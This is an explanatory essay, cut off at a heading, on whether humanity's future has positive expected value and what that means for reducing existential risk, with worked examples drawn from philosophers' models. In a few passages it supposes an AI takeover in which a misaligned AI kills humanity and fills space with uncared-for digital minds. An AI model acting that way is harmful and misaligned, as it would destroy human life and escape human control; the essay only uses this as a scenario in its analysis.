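# Is the future good on average? The assumption of a positive expected value and the evidence for it

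## What does it mean to assume that the future is good on average?

The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by how likely each one is. Philosophers use the idea in debates about existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Since the 1980s, some have argued that preventing such an event matters far more than most people think, because so many lives may still lie ahead. This argument works only if those lives would, on balance, add more good than bad to the world. Some of its best-known proponents explicitly assume this and focus on other parts of the case, such as how many lives there might be and how much anyone can do to protect them.

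### The distribution and its mean

V stands for the total value that Earth-originating life adds to the universe from now on. Most writers on the subject take "Earth-originating life" to include both *Homo sapiens* and any successors we may have, biological or not, whose lives matter morally.

Nobody knows what V will be, but we can have a probability distribution over it, which assigns probabilities to the values V might take. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) takes the probability of a risk to be roughly how confident an ideally reasonable observer would be, on the evidence now available, that it will occur. We can interpret the probabilities in a distribution over V the same way. They cannot be frequencies, because the future will happen only once.

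The mean of the distribution, or its expected value, is the sum of all the possible values of V, each multiplied by its probability. Assuming that the future is good on average means assuming that this sum is above zero. This is an average across possible futures, not across the years of a single future.

A positive mean is a different claim from "the future will probably be good". Suppose that V has a 30% chance of being +10, a 50% chance of being 0 and a 20% chance of being −20. Good outcomes are then likelier than bad ones, and there are four chances in five that things turn out no worse than zero. The mean is nevertheless negative:

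0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20) = 3 + 0 − 4 = −1

With the same probabilities, the mean would be zero if the bad outcome were −15 and +1 if it were −10. So someone who shows that good futures are more likely than bad ones still has to show that the bad ones are not bad enough to outweigh them.

Unlikely outcomes can also dominate the mean if they are large. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) illustrates this with the expected number of future lives. A 50% chance that no future people will exist only halves that number. But if the starting estimate is 10 billion lives per century for a million years, giving a 1% chance to a future with a trillion lives per century for 100 million years raises the expected number about a hundredfold. The largest scenario in which one has any credence therefore tends to determine most of the estimate. A 0.01% chance that biological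 humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill are counting lives, but the same arithmetic affects whether the mean value of the future is positive. If lives in the very largest futures were bad, good lives in all the smaller ones could hardly make up for it.

Assuming that the future is good on average requires a way to add up value. The usual one in this literature is the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. A life has positive welfare if it contains more good than bad for whoever lives it, and negative welfare if the reverse is true.

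Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, expresses the total view as a formula. The mean of V is the sum, over all future periods t, of P(t) × N(t) × Q(t), where P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings alive then, and Q(t) is the expected average value of their lives. Multiplying these averages requires Sittler to assume that number and quality vary independently across possible futures. If they don't, the formula can give the wrong sign. For example, suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 billion lives worth +1 each and one with 100 trillion lives worth −0.1 each. The average of the two quality figures is +0.45, but the mean of V is about −5 trillion because the bad future contains far more lives. Sittler expects larger populations to go mostly with better lives, since advanced technology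 would support more people and also improve lives, at least for those who control it.

### Why extinction sits at zero

A mean "above zero" is informative only if we know what zero stands for, and writers usually set zero at extinction. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, measure value by how much better or worse the universe is for having intelligent life from Earth in it. They assign 0 to the total extinction of such life and 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as the one at the 99.99th percentile of one's own distribution. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly equates the value of humanity's future with what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

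Greaves points out that such a quantity is a difference between the values of two outcomes, so it needs no privileged zero on the underlying scale. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome, including extinction, would not change any comparison. The choice of zero is a convention, and it cannot settle whether survival is better than extinction on average. If extinction is set at zero, survival is better on average when the mean is positive and worse when it is negative.

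Under this convention, V includes humanity's effects on other creatures but leaves out value that would exist anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens whom we never meet. V also depends on who would replace us. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that nonhuman life on Earth would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out, and they put about even odds on aliens settling our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If aliens would have used the resources there well, V counts only what our descendants add beyond that. In that case, a future in which machines take over and fill space with worthless structures would have negative value even though nobody in it suffers, because the structures displace something better.

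Usage varies a little. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen uses "the value of the future" to mean how desirable humanity's continued existence is, given that humanity survives. This is a conditional mean, an average over only the futures in which a stated event happens, in this case survival. If extinction is assigned a value of zero, this mean has the same sign as the overall mean, but an average conditional on some other event, such as averting one particular catastrophe, may have a different sign.

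### Where the assumption enters

The modern argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

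Bostrom estimated how much human life the future could hold. If at least a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, there is room for 10^16 more lives of normal length. Bostrom's lower bound rises to 10^34 years of human life if people settle space, and to 10^54 years of subjective experience if minds can run on computers. Even on the smallest figure, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million. Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from this called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

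Bostrom gets from lives to value through his earlier supposition that lives "usually have some significant positive value" and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If average welfare were below zero, multiplying it by the 10^8 lives would give a harm instead of a benefit. In support of the supposition, Bostrom writes that future lives could be considerably better than present ones, which disease, poverty and injustice often mar. That claim concerns what is possible, but the mean also depends on what is likely. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe does not require that one be bad all things considered, although he thinks it reasonable in most cases to suppose that it would be.

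In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) estimates how long civilisation can be expected to last. He argues that it would be overconfident to give it less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If it does last that long, he gives at least a 1% chance that our descendants settle other stars and survive for 100 trillion years. Together, these probabilities give at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 100 trillion years, or at least 10 billion expected years. To estimate value, Beckstead divides history into periods, scores each period and adds up the scores. This method assumes that a period's contribution does not depend on what happens in other periods (Period Independence) or on when it occurs (Temporal Impartiality), and that an uncertain prospect is worth exactly its expected value (Risk Neutrality).

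Another premise, Additionality, is the most relevant to whether the future's expected value is positive. It holds that a period in which "standard good things" happen, such as people living good lives in a well-organised society, is better than one in which nothing of value happens. Good periods therefore count in favour of the future, but the premise doesn't establish that future periods will be good. Beckstead remarks that there is reason to expect the human condition to improve if we avoid premature extinction, and that the worst parts of history may already be behind us. His main thesis is about steering the general trajectory of our descendants, so it arguably depends less on the assumption of a positive expected value than Maxipok does.

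Greaves and MacAskill state the assumption explicitly. On the total view, they write, extinction would be astronomically bad "assuming that on average people have lives of significantly positive welfare". They hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, or 10^14 if one gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds. On that assumption about welfare, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is equivalent to saving 10^16 lives on the main estimate and a million on the restricted one.

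They also accept that if the assumption fails, reducing the risk of extinction would no longer be good in expectation. Their broader position, strong longtermism, is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They argue that this view would still hold, because some actions improve a civilisation that will exist either way. Their example is influencing the goals of an artificial superintelligence that might come to hold power permanently.

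Sittler gave the name "future-optimism" to the premise that average well-being Q(t) is positive, at least in the periods that matter most. He notes that if most of the future were bad, raising P(t) or N(t) would generally do more harm than good.

MacAskill and Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value and F is the expected value of the future if we do. They assume that F is positive, so that raising S is worthwhile. With one of their illustrative pairs of values, S = 0.95 and F = 0.05, raising S by 0.01 adds 0.0005 to the expected value, and raising F by 0.01 adds 0.0095. If F were −0.05 instead, raising S by 0.01 would subtract 0.0005, but raising F by 0.01 would still add 0.0095. So if F is negative, work that only makes survival more likely is harmful, while work that improves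 the futures in which we survive is still valuable.

### Thorstad's Simple Model

A small model shows how completely the results can depend on whether the future's value is positive or negative. Thorstad takes the model from the philosopher Toby Ord and calls it the Simple Model in *High risk, low reward*. The model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe. It also assumes that every such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

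Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, and gains v for each century it gets through. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times a single century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every term in the sum contains that first factor once, so the new total is v(1 − r + fr)/r, or v(1 − r)/r + fv, which makes the action worth fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is high, cutting it by the same fraction removes more percentage points, but the expected future it protects is shorter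 by just enough to cancel the gain.

Thorstad goes on to let later centuries be worth more than earlier ones, with v as the value of the present century.

| Value of later centuries | Expected value of the future | Worth of cutting this century's risk by f | Worth if r = 20%, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | v(1 − r)/r | fv | 0.1v |
| Grows in proportion to time | v(1 − r)/r² | fv/r | 0.5v |
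| Grows with the square of time | v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³ | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v |

An action that cut the risk in every century at once would be worth v/r × f/(1 − f) on the constant-value version, which is five-ninths of v for the same numbers. Each of these results is v multiplied by a positive number, so reducing risk is good in all of them if v is positive and bad by the same amounts if v is negative. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he challenges only the size of the benefit. He and his opponents both treat v as positive.

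In the model, the value of a century can grow but never change sign, which leaves out a complication. Suppose that the next two centuries are worth −1 each and all later ones +1. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is +1.12. At 50% it is −0.5, because humanity would probably not last to see the good centuries. Reducing this century's risk multiplies the whole sum by a number greater than one, so it raises the expected value if the risk is 20% per century but lowers it if the risk is 50%.

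### The shapes that writers have drawn

The assumed shape of the distribution of the future's value can determine whether its mean is positive or negative before anyone looks at evidence. One influential view divides likely futures into two clusters. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines this idea precisely and calls it Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, much of the probability lies at low or near-zero value, much at some high positive value, and little in between, and no action can move outcomes outside the two clusters.

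The difference between the two wordings can change the sign of the mean. If "very bad" means worthless, a fifty-fifty split between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5, and no other split can bring the mean below zero. If "very bad" means full of suffering, at −2 say, a fifty-fifty split between −2 and 1 has a mean of −0.5. Forethought's definition of Dichotomy almost rules out such futures, so anyone who accepts Dichotomy has already accepted a positive mean.

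It also implies that middling futures are very unlikely, which Forethought mainly disputes. Forethought imagines a world government that would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0 but make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, this government would be an improvement, even though it lowers the expected value from 99% to 95% of what a safe and free future would be worth. Bostrom defends the two clusters by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations may drift towards the optimum over time. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might never care to pursue the optimum, and that different groups may divide up space and use their shares very differently, so the total value could fall anywhere along the scale.

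A less restrictive model allows intermediate values but still no negative ones. It treats V as a fraction of its maximum, between 0 and 1, and spreads probability over that interval. The beta distribution is convenient for this. When its two parameters are equal, the mean is always 0.5, and as they increase together the shape changes from two spikes at the ends to a flat line and then to a single hump in the middle. Such curves are useful for asking whether to work on survival or on quality. They can't help determine whether the expected value is positive, because any distribution on this interval has a positive mean unless all of its probability is exactly at zero. The log-normal and Pareto distributions, two common curves with long upper tails, have the same limitation. Forethought rejects both in their standard form as descriptions of how much value future people will get from their resources,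 because people can also use resources to produce suffering.

Once the scale extends below zero, the mean depends heavily on how far down it goes. Some philosophers hold that goodness has an upper limit, so that a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people might already be close to the best possible. A lower limit on badness is harder to believe in, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Forethought combines these two views. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst outcome would lie more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best lies above it. Anyone who gave that worst outcome a probability greater than 1 in 10^22 would have to conclude that the mean is negative. As before, the conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the scale, though here it favours the pessimist.

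A distribution symmetrical around zero has a mean of zero, unless its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, a problem Wilkinson (2022) discusses in *The unexpected value of the future*. Forethought expects the distribution of the future's value to be asymmetrical, because some future actors will probably try to produce as much good as they can, while a much smaller but nonzero number may try to produce as much bad as they can. This adds probability to both ends of the scale, but more to the upper end. Whether the mean is positive or negative then depends on how much rarer the second group is, how much of the world's resources it controls, and whether a given amount of resources can produce more misery than happiness.

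## Which average decides whether preventing a given catastrophe does good?

Suppose that a health programme lowers the probability of a pandemic that would kill everyone, and that it has no other effect. In many possible futures no such pandemic was ever coming, and in some others it strikes in spite of the programme. The programme makes a difference only in the remaining futures, where the pandemic would have struck without it. Together, those futures have a probability equal to the reduction in risk, so the programme changes expected value by

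reduction in the probability of the catastrophe × (mean of V given that the programme averted it − mean of V given that it happens)

Strictly, both of these conditional means should cover only the futures in which the programme makes the difference. The overall mean of V differs from both because it also includes futures that the programme doesn't change. The future can therefore be good on average even if preventing a particular catastrophe does no good.

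The benefit of preventing a catastrophe has the same sign as the overall mean if the catastrophe is just as likely and just as preventable in good worlds as in bad ones, and if it leaves nothing of value or disvalue behind. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth in an otherwise empty universe would come close to meeting both conditions. Thorstad's Simple Model meets them, because the risk in it is unrelated to how good a century is and nothing follows a catastrophe. Most of the risks that people work on probably fail at least one.

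### Saved worlds may be worse than average

*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) points out that the future may be very good in expectation, yet not good in expectation given that we have just averted a particular risk. In Trammell's example, violence may go on declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain, so that we can never do better than, say, one world war per century. If the peaceful hypothesis is likelier and would make the future very good, while the violent one would make it very bad, then the future is good on average. But a war that threatens extinction is much more likely if the violent hypothesis is true, so anyone who prevents such a war has probably saved a violent world. Trammell compares the risk of war in this case to a fuse that cuts the power before the house burns.

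Someone who accepts these assumptions might support deflecting asteroids, which hit peaceful and violent worlds equally often, but oppose the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to prevent nuclear attacks.

MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example of a similar case, using their scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future 100%. In this example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%, and the future is worth 19% provided that we survive. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. Before we learn anything more, the expected value of surviving is 10% and the expected risk is 20%.

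Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened but for our efforts. MacAskill and Trammell take the probability of learning this in each kind of world to be equal to that world's risk. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run becomes

P(badly run | averted) = (0.38 × 0.5) / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95

and the expected value of the future that we have saved is

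0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 0.95% + 0.95% = 1.9%

An extra percentage point of survival is thus worth about a fifth of what the 10% figure would suggest.

Preventing the catastrophe is still good here, because even the badly run world is slightly better than extinction. Suppose instead that it is slightly worse, at −2%. The average of the two worlds is then (19% − 2%)/2 = +8.5%, but the expected value of a saved future is

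0.95 × (−2%) + 0.05 × 19% = −1.9% + 0.95% = −0.95%

The sign has flipped. The table compares four averages that one might have in mind when asking whether the future is good.

| Average | Badly run world at +1% | Badly run world at −2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving, averaged over the two worlds | 10% | 8.5% |
| Overall mean of V, counting catastrophe as zero | 9.62% | 8.69% |
| Mean of V given that we survive without the effort | 12.0% | 10.9% |
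| Mean of V given that the effort averted a catastrophe | 1.9% | −0.95% |

Only the last row shows whether the effort does good. Removing the risk entirely would raise the overall mean from 9.62% to 10% in the first column but lower it from 8.69% to 8.5% in the second. In this example, averting the catastrophe does harm if the badly run world is worth less than −1%, even though the overall mean stays positive until that world is worth less than about −30%.

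MacAskill and Trammell accept that this could really happen. Worlds with a high risk of extinction may also have more threats and other sources of astronomical suffering. If so, averting a catastrophe could be bad on some moral views, even if the future is better than extinction in expectation.

They also note that high risk probably persists. Nobody knows how large the risk per year is, and most preventable catastrophes occur in possible worlds where it is large. In the Simple Model, suppose that the risk per century is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. A humanity that gets through this century can expect a future worth 100 centuries in the first case and five in the second, or 52.5 on average. But if someone has just averted a catastrophe, the probability of the higher risk rises to about 95%, and the expected future shrinks to about 9.5 centuries. This lowers the value of saving the world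 but doesn't make it harmful.

### When the correction runs the other way

High risk can also be a sign of a better future, as in a counterexample that MacAskill and Trammell give to their own argument. If AI developers could in principle get a great deal of capability out of a given amount of computation (high algorithmic efficiency), AI systems will probably become dangerous more quickly, which makes an AI takeover more likely. But future people could then also produce more value with each unit of computation. So if we prevent an AI takeover, we have some evidence that we live in a world with more to gain. In the two-world example, giving the well-run world the 38% risk raises the expected value of a saved future to 0.95 × 19% + 0.05 × 1% = 18.1%. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument for a lower value is stronger on balance, mainly because they doubt that algorithmic efficiency is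 closely tied to either risk or value, but they call the matter debatable.

The correction depends on the prevention effort as well as the catastrophe. The calculation above assumes that the effort stops the same share of catastrophes in both worlds, but an arms treaty might work mostly where governments keep their promises. If it stops half of the catastrophes in the well-run world and one in 38 in the badly run one, it removes one percentage point of risk in each. A world saved by the treaty is then equally likely to be either one, and the expected value of a saved future stays at 10%. Trammell makes a similar observation about attempts to widen people's moral concern. If these lower the risk of extinction at all, they do so by making people kinder, so the worlds they save tend to be good ones.

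One reader of Trammell's essay objected to the nuclear example because much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are weaker evidence of a violent species than deliberate attacks. Trammell granted that preventing nuclear war might therefore differ little from deflecting asteroids, although any work against deliberate attacks would still save violent worlds disproportionately. Another reader argued that if someone would have started a nuclear war this decade, that is evidence about humanity's present tendencies, which a civilisation with centuries ahead of it may learn to temper. This reader compared letting the war happen on such evidence to letting a child keep a gun because an accident would prove the child reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against putting much weight on the nuclear case, but replied that risk and value could also be linked through technology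 or something else.

A more general objection is that the long-run value of the future may depend mostly on facts that hold in every world, such as that agents tend to seek what makes them happier. If so, learning that we barely survived should hardly change our estimate. Trammell thought this might be right but wanted someone to work it out before relying on it. Nobody has measured how risk and quality vary together across possible worlds, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Lukas Gloor commented in 2022 that he had used the reasoning in many places to compare ways of improving the long-term future, but was not sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion. The correction should probably be largest for catastrophes that people bring about through lasting faults of character or institutions, and smallest for natural ones.

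If people are working to prevent a war, that is itself a hopeful sign about the species. Under evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on what we should expect given that we perform it, so the hopeful sign counts in the act's favour. It doesn't count under causal decision theory, because only what the act brings about matters. Trammell notes that the two theories could lead to different conclusions about whether to save the world, if saving it would cause more harm than good but finding ourselves doing so would be good news.

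### What comes after the catastrophe

The mean of V after the catastrophe needn't be zero either. Value counts as zero when all life that began on Earth is gone. But most catastrophes that could kill every human would leave other species alive, and something else might later settle the space that humanity would have used.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz work out what this means for people who disagree about whether human settlement of space would be good in expectation. Ana thinks it would be bad, and Chris thinks it would be good. The paper focuses on futures in which a civilisation settles space because those contain most of the beings who might ever live. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect another civilisation to be worse than ours by our own standards, because the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly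 on human culture and brain structure. If Ana agrees, she should expect another civilisation to be even worse than ours, which counts in favour of keeping humanity alive. For Chris, the possibility of another civilisation could count for or against doing so.

To see this in symbols, let G and B be the amounts of value and disvalue that a spacefaring humanity would create, so that its net value is G − B. If humanity dies out, another civilisation settles space with probability p. Its ratio of value to disvalue is k times ours, and the total amount of the two is a times ours, where k and a both lie between 0 and 1. The expected value of extinction is then

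p × a(G + B) × (kG/B − 1) / (kG/B + 1)

If G is less than B, as Ana believes, kG/B is below one and the expression is negative. So for Ana, human extinction is worse than an empty universe. If G is greater than B, the expression can be positive, zero or negative.

The following figures are only an illustration, based on the assumptions that another civilisation would appear with a probability of 60%, and that it would have half our ratio of value to disvalue (k = 0.5) and create 80% as much value and disvalue combined as we would (a = 0.8).

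| Estimate of humanity | G and B | Value of survival if nothing replaces us | Expected value of extinction | Value of survival, allowing for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 40 and 60 | −20 | −24 | +4 |
| Chris's, if mildly optimistic | 60 and 40 | +20 | −7 | +27 |
| Chris's, if very optimistic | 80 and 20 | +60 | +16 | +44 |

Ana still thinks that humanity will do more harm than good, but she should now want it to survive. This reversal requires the other civilisation to be more than 1/p times as bad as ours, or about 1.7 times here, and by Ana's figures it is twice as bad. If p fell below 50%, she would go back to preferring extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest setting p lower than the bare probability of a replacement, because a civilisation that starts later will probably reach less of space.

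The argument also depends on k being no greater than one. Several people who read a draft of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's paper said their own considered values would not depend on anything specifically human. Such people have less reason to expect a non-human civilisation to be worse than ours. Humanity might even be unusually bad at cooperation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that intelligent ants, for example, might be less likely to lose control of AI, though they doubt that such specific guesses are robust. If an alien civilisation's aims had nothing to do with ours, it might create little that we would call good or bad. In that case a is close to zero, and Ana has much less reason to change her mind.

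MacAskill and Trammell consider aliens who would use resources exactly as well as we would. Without us, the aliens would use a fraction A of the resources that we would have used. If both civilisations exist, they split the contested resources equally. If humanity's future would be worth f in a universe without aliens, it is worth f − fA/2 once we subtract what the aliens lose. When A is 1, that is half of f. The stakes are smaller for both optimists and pessimists, but neither has a reason to change their mind. So whether Ana should want humanity to survive depends on whether its successors would be worse than we are, and by how much, not just on whether there would be successors.

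### Why a pandemic and an AI takeover differ

If a pandemic killed every human, another species would have hundreds of millions of years to develop a civilisation. The result would therefore be a long delay, perhaps followed by a civilisation of evolved animals with interests of their own.

An AI that killed everyone, on the other hand, would probably settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that it might create vast numbers of digital minds because they were useful to it, without caring how they felt. A pessimist who expects this would think a spacefaring human civilisation bad, but the AI's worse. Someone who values a human future at −20, the aftermath of a pandemic at −5 and the aftermath of an AI takeover at −30 should think that preventing the pandemic does harm (−20 + 5 = −15) and that preventing the takeover does good (−20 + 30 = +10). Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude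 that pessimists have particular reason to support work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims that people intend them to have.

That conclusion depends on what the AI would do. If it felt nothing, made no minds that could feel, and took nothing from anyone, its takeover would be worth zero, and a pessimist about humanity would prefer it to our survival. If it displaced aliens, the takeover's value could be far below zero. When the question is how much good it does to prevent a takeover by unfeeling machines with a worthless goal, MacAskill and Trammell suggest making that takeover the zero point to simplify the comparison.

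TianyiQ, a reader of Trammell's essay, suggested ranking the worlds that each kind of work would prevent. TianyiQ guessed, with great uncertainty, that the worst would be one in which humans survive but fall far short of their potential, followed by one in which a pandemic has killed all humans, one run by misaligned AI, and one in which the Earth has been destroyed. This order treats the emptiest world as the least bad, so it seems to assume that whatever exists in the others would be bad on balance. Someone who expects humans' evolved successors to do well would instead rank the pandemic world as the least bad.

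Wild animals matter to the comparison even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that humanity's main effect on them so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. Our extinction would allow more wild animals to live, which counts in favour of our survival if their lives are bad on balance and against it if their lives are good. In either case, people may one day be able to improve those lives cheaply, as they already do on a small scale by vaccinating wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give these considerations little weight in the overall estimate, because futures confined to the Earth contain only a small share of all expected beings.

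Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer pessimists one more reason to favour survival, which is that the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Their rough calculation takes the viewpoint of someone who cares only about reducing disvalue:

- There is a 20% probability that we would conclude, on reflection, that the universe is already full of things that matter morally.
- If it is, people use 25% of their altruistic resources to reduce disvalue that already exists.
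- Future agents spend 40 times as much on aims that match our considered values as on aims directly opposed to them.

Our descendants then create disvalue with about 1/40, or 2.5%, of these resources and relieve it with about 20% × 25% = 5%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe the inputs as wild guesses and the result as an upper bound, since there may not be enough suffering within reach to use up the 25%. If the ratio were below 21 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, and the other figures were unchanged, our descendants would cause more suffering than they relieved.

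### Side effects

So far we have assumed that the programme only lowers the probability of extinction. Real efforts also change the futures in which extinction would not have happened, and those are much more numerous.

Large epidemics, nuclear war and runaway climate change are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies than to kill everyone. Work that makes them less likely to cause extinction usually makes these lesser disasters less likely too. Peter Wildeford also wrote in *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate on existential risk, that much ordinary work on catastrophic risk deals with many threats besides extinction, because killing everyone is very hard.

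Lesser disasters could have lasting effects on their survivors. For example, countries short of resources might race each other to build dangerous technologies, including AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also cite Beckstead's argument that the present is a time of unusual social progress compared with most of history, and that since we hardly understand what drives this progress, we can't be confident it would resume after a collapse. But Paul Christiano, whom they also cite, thinks a civilisation that collapsed and was rebuilt would keep most of its potential for doing good, provided people kept reflecting on ethics. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They exclude AI takeover because it is more likely to end in extinction than in a partial collapse.

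Preventing extinction also tends to require cooperation. If a single group could release a deadly virus or start a nuclear war, governments have to coordinate to stop it. Arrangements such as monitoring for new diseases or limiting the spread of nuclear weapons also make countries feel less threatened by smaller attacks. A more peaceful and stable world would probably develop AI more carefully. Broad diplomacy does more for cooperation than narrow technical projects do, but those projects are often more neglected and so a more promising way to reduce extinction risk.

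These side effects matter most to people who are otherwise most sceptical. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine someone with an unusual and settled moral view that gives priority to preventing suffering. They think such a person would find narrowly targeted work to prevent extinction roughly neutral, and that the main consideration in its favour would be its effects on stability and lesser disasters. Gloor, starting from a similar moral view, tentatively reached a less favourable verdict. Gloor thought greater stability would help, but probably not enough to outweigh the greater chance of a vast future in which things could go badly wrong.

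### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Forethought gives a formula that puts survival and side effects into one sum. It compares an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money in question. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the mean of V given that we avoid it, with the value of the catastrophe set at zero. The action changes expected value by

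(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Forethought calls the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, which is the value of making catastrophe less likely. The part after the plus sign is the trajectory impact, the value of changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Forethought's imagined world government removes a 1% risk of extinction, so its existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01. It also lowers the quality of the future, so its trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05.

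As in MacAskill and Trammell's model, if the mean is negative, extra survival is harmful but improvements in quality are still valuable. A single action can both increase survival and improve quality. Suppose an action raises P from 0.80 to 0.81 when K is −0.10. The existential impact is −0.001, but raising K by a little over 0.0012 would offset this. Modest side effects on K can therefore justify an effort to reduce extinction risk even for someone who thinks the future is bad on average.

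Improving the trajectory may be harder to agree on, though. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of Forethought's argument, objected that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. If K is negative, the goal that rival governments could most easily share is harmful.

The sign of K also depends on what follows the catastrophe. Because the formula sets the value of the catastrophe at zero, K measures how much better a surviving humanity is than whatever would replace it. In Ana's case, humanity's future is worth −20 and extinction −24, so K is +4 and raising P is good. Her K might be quite different for an AI takeover than for a pandemic.

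Saving people from a particular catastrophe may not be worthwhile even if the existential impact is positive, because K_b is an average over the worlds that survive without help, and the worlds that need help may be worse. If an effort removes the whole risk in the two-world example with the badly run world at −2%, P rises from 0.8 to 1, and the existential impact is 0.2 × 10.86% = +2.17%. But more badly run worlds now survive, which lowers the average among survivors from 10.86% to 8.5%. The trajectory impact is therefore −2.36%, and the total is −0.19%. This loss comes entirely from the worlds the effort added, since it made no surviving world worse.

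## Do the present world and its history point to a positive average?

The formulas for the value of preventing a catastrophe need an estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. The most direct way to get one is by extrapolation. We judge whether the world today contains more good than bad, see which way things have been moving, and suppose that the future will be more of the same on a larger scale. Parfit took up the question in a late book, but Mogensen describes his discussion as brief and inconclusive. Parfit believed that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which, as Mogensen remarks, is a much weaker claim than that they will.

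On the total view, the value of the present world is a sum over every kind of being that can fare well or badly. Each kind contributes

number alive × moral weight × average welfare

Moral weight is how much such a being's best and worst experiences count compared with a human's. Average welfare is how well these beings do within that range, from −1 for the worst life they could have to +1 for the best. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the values in this sum for a future in which humanity, much as we know it, settles space and takes animals along.

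### How many beings there are

About 8 billion humans are alive. *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (Our World in Data, 2023) estimates that around 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any given time. That is 74% of all farmed land animals, which implies a total of about 31 billion. The article's central estimate for farmed fish is 111 billion, with a range of 39 to 216 billion. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (McKay and Shah, 2025) cites an estimate that there are about 230 billion farmed shrimps.

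Welfare builds up over time, so adding it up requires the number of animals alive at once rather than the number killed each year. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, nearly three times the number alive at once. The annual figure is higher because most chickens die within two months of hatching and are replaced.

Wild animals are far more numerous. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) assumes 100 billion wild mammals at any time and calls this extremely conservative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues later combined measurements from around 500 sites and estimated that the soil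 holds about 10^19 arthropods, or a little over a billion per human, which is within that range. About 95% of them are mites and springtails, which are tiny wingless relatives of insects.

### Are human lives good on balance?

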